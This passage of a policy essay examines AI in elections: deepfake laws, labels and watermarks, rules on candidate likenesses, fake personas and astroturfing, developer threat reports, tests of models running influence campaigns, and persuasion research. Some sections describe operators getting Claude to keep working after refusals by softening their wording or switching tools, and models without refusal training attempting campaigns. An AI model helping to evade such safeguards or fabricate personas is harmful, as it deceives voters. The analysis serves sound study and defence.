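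The court refused to rehear the case. By August 2026, the case was on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The trial court had paused X's constitutional claims in 2025, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported. That December, the trial court dismissed X's separate Section 230 claim for lack of standing because X hadn't shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

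The constitutional question therefore remained open, but the ban looks vulnerable because it applies even if nobody relied on the lie. So does Minnesota's law on false voting information, which the same appeals court partly blocked in August 2026.

When Dale Leal (2026) surveyed political ads in late October, in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, no federal law regulated their use of AI. OpenAI supports a Senate bill, S. 1213, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates as part of federal election activity. Because it requires knowledge, the bill is narrower than Hawaii's law, which covered recklessness. A court would still ask, as Mendez did, whether the government could protect voters without restricting speech.

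### Whether labels change what viewers believe

A label can't help viewers who don't notice it. The Talarico ad carried the words "AI GENERATED" for almost its entire length, in small, mostly faint type in a bottom corner. Farid, who analyses fakes professionally, told Dale that he missed them the first time.

Viewers who notice a disclaimer may still be influenced by the ad. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't prevent false ads from persuading voters. He was summarizing other work, and his comment leaves open whether a large, blunt label would work better than a faint one. But it is consistent with many psychology experiments in which people continued to rely on a claim after learning that it was false. For example, a viewer can know that Ossoff never said the line about Instagram and still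 think of him as someone who has never seen a farm.

Courts have had trouble getting good evidence on whether corrections work. In Minnesota, the state submitted two expert declarations to argue that counter-speech isn't enough against deepfakes. The judge excluded one because it cited a nonexistent article generated by ChatGPT.

The limited evidence gives developers little reason to assume that a label makes a deceptive video safe. A label is still worth adding for the viewers who read it.

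### What metadata and watermarks miss

Developers can also mark a file in ways that software can read. One method is provenance metadata, an attached record of which tool made the file and when. OpenAI uses a standard called C2PA, which adds a cryptographic signature that makes changes to the record detectable. Because the record is separate from the image itself, a screenshot doesn't copy it, and platforms often strip it when a user uploads a file. Reposting can also erase the disclosures that Colorado's deepfake law requires campaigns to put in the metadata.

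A watermark is harder to lose because it is a pattern in the pixels, too faint for people to see. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark, which it says can survive screenshots and other changes. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted an image that appeared to show Talarico as a woman, and Google's Gemini assistant determined that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of it. Tuquero doesn't say how Gemini determined this, but a surviving watermark is the likely explanation.

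OpenAI is previewing a public tool that checks an image for both kinds of mark. An OpenAI watermark is good evidence of where the image came from. If the tool finds nothing, the image could be a photograph, come from an open-weight model that doesn't mark its images, or have had its mark edited out. Most voters will never run the check, so it mainly helps journalists and the platforms.

Even a perfect watermark would show only that AI was involved. Kohls's joke, a serious forgery, and a real photograph that a campaign had edited with AI to remove a lamp post would all carry the same mark.

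### Choosing a rule for candidates' likenesses

The simplest rule is to refuse every AI image, video or voice of a candidate. This would have stopped the Ossoff and Talarico ads, but it would also stop a cartoonist from making a caricature and a candidate from producing a Spanish version of her own speech in her own voice. The rule would work worst in small races, because a model that recognises every senator may not recognise a school board candidate.

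A policy that allows labeled likenesses still permits all those uses, but the label may be hard to notice, and it is lost when someone like Musk reposts the video without it. A developer could build a large label into the picture, but a user can crop it out, and satirists have good reason to dislike it.

An exception for obvious satire protects more comedy if reviewers can tell which satire is obvious. Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas released an ad in which his rival John Cornyn dances happily with a Democratic congresswoman, and few viewers would mistake it for news footage. The Harris video is much less obviously satire. Its writers meant it as a joke, but the officials who saw it without the script found it realistic.

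OpenAI chose another approach in October 2026. When a user asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, ChatGPT now produces a cartoon-style illustration. For example, a request for a poll worker throwing ballots into a bin produces a drawing that can illustrate an opinion piece but won't pass for a news photograph. This also prevents people with legitimate uses for realistic images from getting them, such as a film-maker or a county clerk training staff to spot fakes. And someone who wants to deceive people can still use another program to make the drawing look real.

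A cartoon that tells people to vote on the wrong day misleads them just as a photograph would, and OpenAI says its bans on interference and demobilization still apply to cartoons. As OpenAI describes it, the measure that turns images into cartoons covers certain scenes, not candidates in general, so it wouldn't by itself have turned a realistic picture of Ossoff on a farm into a drawing.

The best rule combines these approaches. A developer should judge the file as a stranger would see it, without its title, caption or label. If the stranger would mistake it for a genuine record of a real candidate saying or doing something that never happened, the model should decline to make it realistic and offer a version that can't be mistaken for one. That version can be a cartoon, or audio read by a narrator who sounds nothing like the candidate. Such a narrator would have made the fake Biden robocall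 useless. Candidates could still consent to the use of their likeness, as in the Spanish speech.

This rule would deny Kohls the voice that made his video funny. American courts probably wouldn't let a state impose it, but a developer can. A developer's rule would also restrict Kohls less than a law would, since he could still hire an impressionist and publish the same script without risking a lawsuit. If every developer adopted the rule, though, satirists who can't afford an impressionist would have fewer alternatives.

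Under this rule, the model could make the Republican committee's ad about Talarico's posts. It would show each post on screen with its date, have a narrator read it, and leave out the remarks he never made. The model could also make Collins an ad that attacks Ossoff's votes and asks whether he has ever met a farmer.

The same test separates written jokes from invented quotations. A mock interview in which Ossoff asks whether cows come with a charger is plainly a joke, even without its headline. But a single plausible sentence in quotation marks, followed by his name and a date, can't be clearly recognized as a joke, even if the user means to post it on a comedy page.

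## Fake speakers and hidden sponsors

The fake video of Senator Ossoff showed him saying things he never said. A campaign can also deceive voters by inventing the speakers, even if everything they say is accurate. Suppose a consultant for a mayoral candidate who has promised a new bus line asks an AI assistant to write fifty letters to local newspapers, then signs each with the name of a different invented resident. The figures about fares and passenger numbers are all correct, so a fact-checker would find that only the signatures are false.

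Readers who see ten of these letters in print will reasonably conclude that many of their neighbours want the bus line and came to that view without the campaign's help. Both conclusions are unfounded, though no letter states either. Councillors can make the same mistake, because they often treat their mail as a rough measure of what voters care about.

Astroturfing of this kind is older than today's AI models. In 2017 the FCC invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million of them, mostly using real people's names without their consent. A college student who opposed the repeal sent more than 7 million under invented names. Many of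 the fakes repeated the same text, which helped investigators find them, but an AI model can word every comment differently.

### Anonymous leaflets and disclosed money

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax outside a public meeting in Ohio. Some had her name on them, and she signed others only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio required campaign literature to carry the name and address of whoever was responsible for it, and fined her $100. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the law violated the First Amendment.

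Justice Stevens reasoned that people with unpopular views may have good reason to fear retaliation, and that authors may leave out their names just as they may leave out anything else. Ohio argued that it needed names to catch fraud and libel. But its law applied to accurate leaflets too, and Stevens pointed out that the state already had a separate ban on campaign lies. (That part of his argument has aged badly, since the Sixth Circuit struck down Ohio's ban in 2016.)

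The Court was much more willing to let governments require disclosure of who pays. Citizens United v. FEC (2010) allowed corporations and unions to spend freely on election advertising, but eight of the nine justices also upheld the disclosure rules. Federal law required certain broadcast ads to name whoever was responsible for them. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on such ads also had to file a report naming some of their donors. The Court held that this information helps voters decide how much weight to give a message. Justice Thomas dissented on this point because opponents could use donor lists to harass people.

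The two decisions are compatible, since *McIntyre* distinguished requiring someone to report spending from requiring them to sign a personal leaflet. But neither addresses the fifty letters. McIntyre withheld her name but didn't invent a neighbour. Disclosure laws mostly apply to spending, and newspapers print letters for free. The campaign would typically have to report the consultant's fee, but readers couldn't tell from an entry for "communications consulting" who wrote the letters.

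### Laws on bots and artificial voices

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. The law applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content of the communication. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

The law covers only bots, which it defines as online accounts whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated. If the consultant has AI write fifty posts and publishes them by hand, the law doesn't apply. It also applies only on websites and apps with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, which excludes most local newspapers. And because the law covers only bots used to deceive people about the content, it is doubtful that it covers an undisclosed bot that posts only accurate statements.

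In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under a 1991 statute that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". A campaign therefore generally needs a voter's prior consent before it calls their mobile phone with an AI voice, even if the message is true and the candidate approved it. Existing rules require such calls to identify who is responsible for them, but the 2024 ruling didn't require callers to say that the voice is artificial.

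The FCC's ruling on AI voices now carries less weight in court. In McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing private suits under the statute don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation. A judge could still agree with the FCC, and the statute's wording makes that likely.

### Leaving a name off and making one up

In *McIntyre*, Stevens quoted an older New York decision on how readers treat unsigned leaflets: "They can see it is anonymous. They know it is anonymous." Readers can therefore trust the leaflet less. A letter from a made-up "Carol Jennings, Elm Street" gives them no such warning, so they count her as one more resident and assume she knows the local buses.

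A good test is whether a signature makes a false claim that gives readers a reason to believe the message or to count it as additional support. The claim could be about who the speaker is, how many people agree, or whether the speaker is independent of the campaign. This test is better than a rule that lets people withhold a name but never invent one, which would ban every pen name. Hamilton, Madison and Jay signed the Federalist Papers "Publius", after an ancient Roman, and few readers can have thought it was the writer's real name.

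McIntyre's own leaflets came close to deception, since "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" is plural and she had only some help from her son and a friend. But hardly anyone would infer a number from that signature. If she had claimed 400 members, readers would have formed a specific false belief about her support.

A city employee who criticises the mayor under the pseudonym "Night Bus" is withholding her name, and an assistant should help her write. She would be claiming authority she doesn't have if she falsely said she was a retired bus driver, and inventing a supporter if she opened a second account to praise the first.

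A councillor can publish an op-ed that her staff or an AI model drafted, as long as she has read it and stands by it. Readers may assume she wrote it herself, but they mainly need to know whose position it is, and they are right about that. An op-ed becomes deceptive if the named author never approved it, or if a bus manufacturer arranged it and paid a professor to sign it as an independent expert.

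If fifty real residents read and sign a form letter, the newspaper gets fifty letters from fifty people who agree with it. A campaign may also want fifty differently worded versions, so that editors don't discard them as duplicates. This case is harder because the count is accurate, but the letters look as though each person wrote their own. An assistant can reasonably help if every signer sees and approves their own version. It shouldn't make up personal details, such as a daughter who missed her exam because the bus was late.

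A network of invented accounts is deceptive even if every post is accurate, because the accounts represent people who don't exist. Twenty accounts that each identify themselves as the campaign's automated assistants may be annoying, but they aren't deceptive, because nobody will mistake them for twenty voters.

### How Anthropic's rule handles these cases

Anthropic's November 2026 section on deceptive campaigns draws roughly the same line. It bans faking a message's origin or how widely it is supported, and it also covers bots that claim to be human. The consultant breaks the rule as soon as he invents one resident, so enforcing it doesn't require deciding how many letters count as a campaign. Anthropic prohibits fake personas only when someone creates them "in order to mislead people", which makes this rule easier to apply fairly than its broader ban on misleading political information.

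The clause on sponsorship is less precise. It forbids customers to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal" who sponsors content meant to influence the public or officials. Read literally, this might cover a modern McIntyre who pays for her own unsigned leaflets, but it shouldn't, because her readers can see that nobody has signed them. The clause makes more sense if it covers only messages presented as independent of whoever paid for them. If a power company funds "Residents for Lower Bills" and hides its role, readers think they are hearing from its customers. Anthropic's policy forbids that arrangement, although American law often allows it.

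The policy also doesn't specify how far up the chain of funding disclosure has to go. A tenants' union that publishes a leaflet under its own name has identified the sponsor, and its members' names can stay private. But if an organisation exists only to pass on one company's money, naming the organisation doesn't reveal who is behind the message. Anthropic could clarify this by asking whether the named group decides the message itself.

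The section's newest idea is its ban on planting disguised content to influence AI answers. If a voter asks an assistant whether the bus line is popular, it may search the web and find ten apparently unrelated local news sites reporting strong support. If the campaign runs all ten, the assistant may treat one source as ten. The voter may see only a short summary, so they are less likely to notice the connection than someone who visited the sites. A campaign can still publish a page about its bus policy under its own name and hope that AI systems cite it.

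### Who ran the operations that developers found

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic measured their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. In Category Six, a campaign triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

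| Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Main audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A media coordinator for a Russian state-directed operation | Central African Republic | Four |
| Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda institutions | Iran and other countries | Three |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | UN bodies, European politicians, social media users | Three |
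| One person promoting Bangladesh's Awami League, a party out of power | Rural Bangladesh | Three |
| A French advertising agency | United States, Brazil, France, Democratic Republic of Congo | Two |
| An Istanbul technology company | Malaysia | Two |
| People linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Two |
| One operator, apparently a marketer | Kenya | One |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, worldwide | None given |

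Governments were behind several of the cases, but a rule aimed only at foreign states would have missed much of the rest. The French agency responsible for the network of about 70 fake news sites took different political sides depending on who was paying, and Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed it. In Bangladesh, Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League directed or funded the operator.

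The Kenyan case closely resembles the fifty letters. The operator gave Claude talking points and had it turn them into batches of 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public comment. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator also advertised shops this way. Someone could honestly hold every opinion in the posts, but the deception was pretending that many people had expressed them independently. As far as Anthropic could tell, the posts reached no real audience.

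Most of the content in the nine cases attracted little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came where state media already had listeners or viewers, as with the radio station in the Central African Republic. The ratings suggest that AI makes text easy to produce but doesn't supply an audience. But they are limited evidence, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and could include only operations it had caught, some of them before they had time to grow. The scale also measures how far content travelled, not whether it changed anyone's vote.

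OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a similar mixture of real and invented sources. Accounts very likely in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some of it credited to the wrong people. Much of this work was genuine scholarship, which made the institute look credible. OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute disputed press coverage of the findings but didn't address UNICEF's denial of a partnership.

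OpenAI's report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, covers two cases. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how a Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The group hired local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Some of its false claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. An Iranian group used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications. One publication had almost 2 million Facebook followers, although that doesn't show how many people read the articles.

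OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, its first at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 had scored above Two. The higher rating should not be attributed to AI, since Bot Mutiny also reports that the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign content with it.

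### Whether a model can run a campaign alone

In all these operations, people chose the goals and did at least some of the work. When Anthropic tested whether models could run such operations without people, models with their safeguards in place refused almost everything. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test on Mythos Preview, describes two scenarios scored against 70 success criteria.

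Without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the model did better than earlier models but was weak at managing networks of personas and coordinating when and where content appeared. Outside evaluators agreed. The more than half of tasks completed without safeguards, which Anthropic reported in April, therefore probably reflects partial progress rather than campaigns that worked from start to finish.

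Claude Opus 5, a later model, did no better by this standard. Anthropic wrote in its system card, a safety report published with the model, that the version without refusal training "remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". The trained version again refused. Anthropic had updated the test since testing Mythos Preview, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 was less capable.

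The refusals offer limited reassurance because the tasks plainly broke Anthropic's rules, leaving the model little to work out. Real operators seldom describe their plans so frankly, and the nine operations in the September report got Claude models to do a great deal of work with their safeguards on. An operation also doesn't need full autonomy to run with little labor. Once the operator in Bangladesh had set up his software, it produced batches of fabricated stories with very little supervision.

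### Why refusing single requests works poorly

A resident who wants a bus line and a consultant who wants fifty letters from invented residents can send an AI assistant the same request for a 150-word letter. Refusing all such requests would deny the resident help, but fulfilling them would give the consultant one of his letters. The wording doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the deception depends on who signs the letter and how many others the same person has ordered.

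Viewpoint doesn't reliably identify fake speakers either. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans of various backgrounds and criticised data centres. Many real Americans object to data centres, so a filter trained to catch those arguments would catch theirs too. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the subject because it needs data centres. It can justify banning these accounts by showing that they belonged to invented people, but not by pointing to their opinions.

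When a model refuses a blatant request, the person can often ask again more carefully. Anthropic found that after Claude balked at requests in the Malaysian operation, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept going. Operators can also switch tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

The model should still refuse when the purpose is clear. If the consultant says that the residents are invented, it should offer instead to write one letter for the campaign to sign, or a draft that real supporters can adapt. But the response shouldn't stop at refusal. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user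 had also asked it to edit status reports that described a much larger set of covert operations. Although editing a report looks innocent, these reports gave OpenAI better evidence than the refused request did.

Investigators who look at whole accounts can see that one customer has written as forty different residents. They can also compare their findings with outside information. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, and the Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI. Developers sometimes see a campaign while its organisers are still preparing it, and can then act before anyone has read the posts.

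This approach requires developers to examine people's political conversations more closely than a filter on single outputs does, and even a low error rate can produce many wrongful bans. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for violations of all kinds. If 1% of those bans had been mistakes, 14,500 accounts would have been closed wrongly.

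Some honest customers will also look suspicious. A union organiser might ask for fifty letters in different voices for fifty bus drivers who have agreed to sign them, and a teacher might want a stack of invented letters for a lesson on astroturfing. Before suspending either account, a reviewer should ask who will sign the letters and whether those people will see the text first. The developer doesn't need the drivers' names, which the drivers may have good reason to keep from their employer. A dishonest customer can lie, but if the letters later appear under the names of people who don't exist, the developer will have clear evidence that the customer meant to deceive.

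## Honest persuasion in volume and aimed at individuals

Suppose the campaign with the 5,000 emails follows every rule discussed so far. It signs each email, checks each fact and says at the bottom that AI wrote the text. It uses its records to choose the topic of each voter's email, but it hasn't deceived anyone. OpenAI still forbids the campaign to use ChatGPT for this, while Anthropic has allowed it to use Claude since November.

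These emails aren't false, so a case for stopping them has to rest on something else. AI makes political messages cheap and personal, and it may make them unusually effective. The low cost is not in dispute, and researchers have measured how effective the messages are and how much of that effect comes from personalization.

### Experiments on persuasive conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o,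 participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

Voters are harder to persuade about candidates, because they already know a lot about them and many are loyal to a party. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, tested this around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The researchers told the model to stay respectful and factual, and to fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences. The experiments on candidates involved more than 5,800 people across the three countries, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary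 in Science.

In the United States, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The American effect may be smaller because voters had already heard so much about Trump and Harris. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the shift remained weeks later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so trickery doesn't explain the result.

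Studies differ on whether chatbots persuade people more than conventional political messages do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same immigration policy. Among 5,198 participants, both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. A second experiment, with 5,267 people and real campaign ads, also found no advantage for the chatbot. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models and found that they outperformed standard campaign ads. Better models are the obvious explanation for the change, although the choice of ads and issues could also matter.

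### Four possible causes

A model's persuasiveness could come from what it knows about the person, the number of facts it supplies, how its developer trained it, or its ability to hold a conversation. These sources call for different rules, and Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison of them.

| Possible cause | What the researchers compared | Difference in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
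| Personal data | A model that had information about the participant, and one that didn't | 0.4 points |
| Factual claims | A model told to argue with facts and evidence, and one told only to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 points |
| Training | The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large | 3.5 points |
| Conversation | A chat, and a 200-word message by the same model | 2.9 and 3.6 points, for two models |

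The causes overlap. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, so part of training's effect was probably to make the model readier to make many claims. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation between all their conditions. The experiments also provide little evidence about the effect of length itself, because participants chose when to stop. The last row therefore measures the benefit of having a conversation at all, which may differ from the benefit of a longer one.

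These figures fit poorly with a policy aimed at personal targeting, since personal data contributed the least. The 5,000 emails are personal but can't respond to the reader. A campaign chatbot, which OpenAI also bans, can draw on all three of the stronger causes without knowing anything about the voter in advance. Written messages still persuade, though. The chats were 41% and 52% more persuasive than the 200-word messages, which implies that reading one moved opinion by about 7 points.

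Other evidence suggests that personal data can make AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4. The model had a clear advantage over human opponents only when it received basic details such as the person's age, education and party. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) interprets existing research as showing that political targeting has modest effects, but also mentions a 2023 experiment in which the benefit depended on the issue. Almost any message changed opinion on a universal basic income, while opinion on an immigration policy changed clearly only when the researchers matched messages to people.

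The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also had fairly little information about each participant. They received the participant's opening opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine demographic and political facts. A company with years of someone's private chats would know far more, and these experiments can't rule out that such knowledge would have a larger effect.

Personal data may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than for tailoring messages. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but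 they increased signing mostly among people who already did. A campaign trying to raise turnout would therefore probably gain more from a list of sympathetic people who rarely vote, which canvassers have used for decades, than from 5,000 variations on an email.

The petition study also suggests that the ranking in the table above might not hold for turnout, so personal data might not come last. The models and prompts that changed opinions the most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Asking a model to argue with facts worked well on opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

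### More claims, and more of them wrong

A campaign that asks a model for its most persuasive case is also likely to get more false statements. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims and checked its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were rated accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop.

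Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. In the average conversation, models made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined settings would therefore produce six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. A campaign that held 5,000 such conversations would make more than 30,000 inaccurate claims to voters, perhaps without anyone on its staff intending to deceive them.

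The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Another form of training made models more accurate without making them noticeably less persuasive. The false claims plausibly arise because a model asked for 20 facts soon runs out of ones it can state reliably. If that is right, a developer can require political material to be accurate without weakening an honest campaign's case.

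The errors may also favour one side. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. According to Nature Asia (2025), this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

The newest model in the Hackenburg accuracy figures dates from early 2025, and later models may be more accurate. A developer would have to test this with requests for persuasion, because a model that answers neutral questions accurately may still be less accurate when someone asks it to win an argument.

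### From a survey answer to a vote

A 10-point shift in a survey doesn't mean that 10% of people will vote differently, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale still opposes the policy. Much of the shift fades within weeks, and in a real campaign the other side can reply. The experiments also paid people for their attention, which no campaign can do for a whole electorate.

Velez and colleagues tested how much this last point matters. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a custom-built AI assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks they divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy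 at the end.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions normally vary. If the policy had been on a ballot, that would have meant about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points on the same imaginary ballot. (The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, so some of it would presumably have faded.)

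The stealth version rarely had a chance to persuade anyone. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had picked a topic that comes up easily and added features to encourage talk about the economy. Only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the midterms, so an assistant promoting a candidate would probably have had even fewer chances.

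The rarity of persuasive conversations is only part of the explanation, because people who had more than twice as many were no more persuaded. A passing mention is a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

A rough calculation shows how these obstacles affect a campaign that uses a chatbot openly. Most of the numbers come from Chen and colleagues, who advertised on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 wrote at least two messages.

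| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| See an ad offering a chat | | 1,000,000 |
| Have a real conversation | 73 in 8,253 | about 8,800 |
| Support the position right afterwards because of it | 13 in 100 | about 1,150 |
| Still support it five weeks later | 5 in 100 instead of 13 | about 440 |
| Would also change outside a survey | 14% of those | about 60 |

The 14% is the median guess of 12 academics and campaign professionals. Chen and colleagues asked them how well survey results on YouTube ads carry over to real campaigns. The guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, which would give about 4 to 265 votes. The table's estimates are also generous because they count everyone who supports the policy as voting accordingly.

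Exposure matters most. If everyone who saw the ad had the conversation, the result would be 7,000 votes, more than 100 times as many. Doubling the persuasive effect would only double the result, and removing all the fading would multiply it by 2.6. A developer worried about AI's influence on elections should therefore pay close attention to how many people talk politics with a chatbot, as well as how persuasive each new model is.

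The choice of discount also determines which method looks cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by ordinary advertising. But they assumed that ads keep only 1% of their survey effect in the real world and that chats keep all of it, which they acknowledge may overstate what chatbots can do. Applying the median guess of 14% to both would lower the cost to about $7 for ads and raise it to between $340 and $530 for chats. The 14% may be too low for chats, since people who open one have chosen to engage. Nobody can yet say with confidence that AI persuasion is cheaper.

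The same approach gives a rough figure for the 5,000 emails. If a written message moves 7 readers in 100, 40% of the effect lasts until Election Day and 14% of that survives outside a survey, the emails would win about 20 votes. If personal data adds 0.4 points, about one of those votes would come from tailoring. With five million emails, tailoring would win about 1,200 votes, which could matter in a very close statewide race. These figures borrow the benefit of tailoring from experiments on conversations, so the true number for emails could easily be several times higher or lower.

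### Manipulation with true statements

Even if the emails win few votes, some could still wrong the people who receive them by manipulating them. Manipulation needs a better definition than "influence that works". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on testing models for dangerous abilities, treats a significant change of opinion as a sign of successful "persuasion and manipulation". By that standard, someone who changes their mind after reading a good argument may have been manipulated.

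Philosophers have offered more useful accounts of manipulation. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what the manipulator thinks is appropriate. On his account, frightening someone about a danger is manipulation if you consider the danger trivial, but not if you consider it real. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, instead defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions.

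Noggle's account excuses a fanatic who sincerely believes that terror is the right response to a zoning proposal. The secrecy account has trouble classifying open pressure as manipulation, such as when a canvasser makes a lonely man feel guilty until he agrees to vote. A developer can combine the two accounts by treating a message as manipulative if its sender wants the recipient to feel or believe more than the sender thinks the facts justify. A message would also be manipulative if it exploits a weakness in the recipient's judgment and would stop working if the campaign explained why it chose that message for that person.

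Fear appeals are often legitimate. The warning "Closing the fire station will add six minutes to response times" is frightening, and rightly so if it's true. The model should help write it, but should refuse if the user says that the closure won't really affect a neighbourhood and that they want to terrify the parents there anyway.

Flattery can fail the definition without doing much harm. If a campaign tells all 5,000 recipients that they are unusually independent thinkers, it doesn't believe the claim. But voters have heard such compliments before, and it would be ridiculous for a developer to suspend accounts over them. The rule needs a threshold of seriousness high enough to exclude ordinary compliments.

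**False urgency** usually involves a lie, such as a made-up deadline, so the rules on deception cover it. But a campaign can also create it without lying. It might give a voter ten minutes to pledge support and accurately say that the offer will then expire, having set that limit only to keep her from thinking. This is manipulation under either half of the definition.

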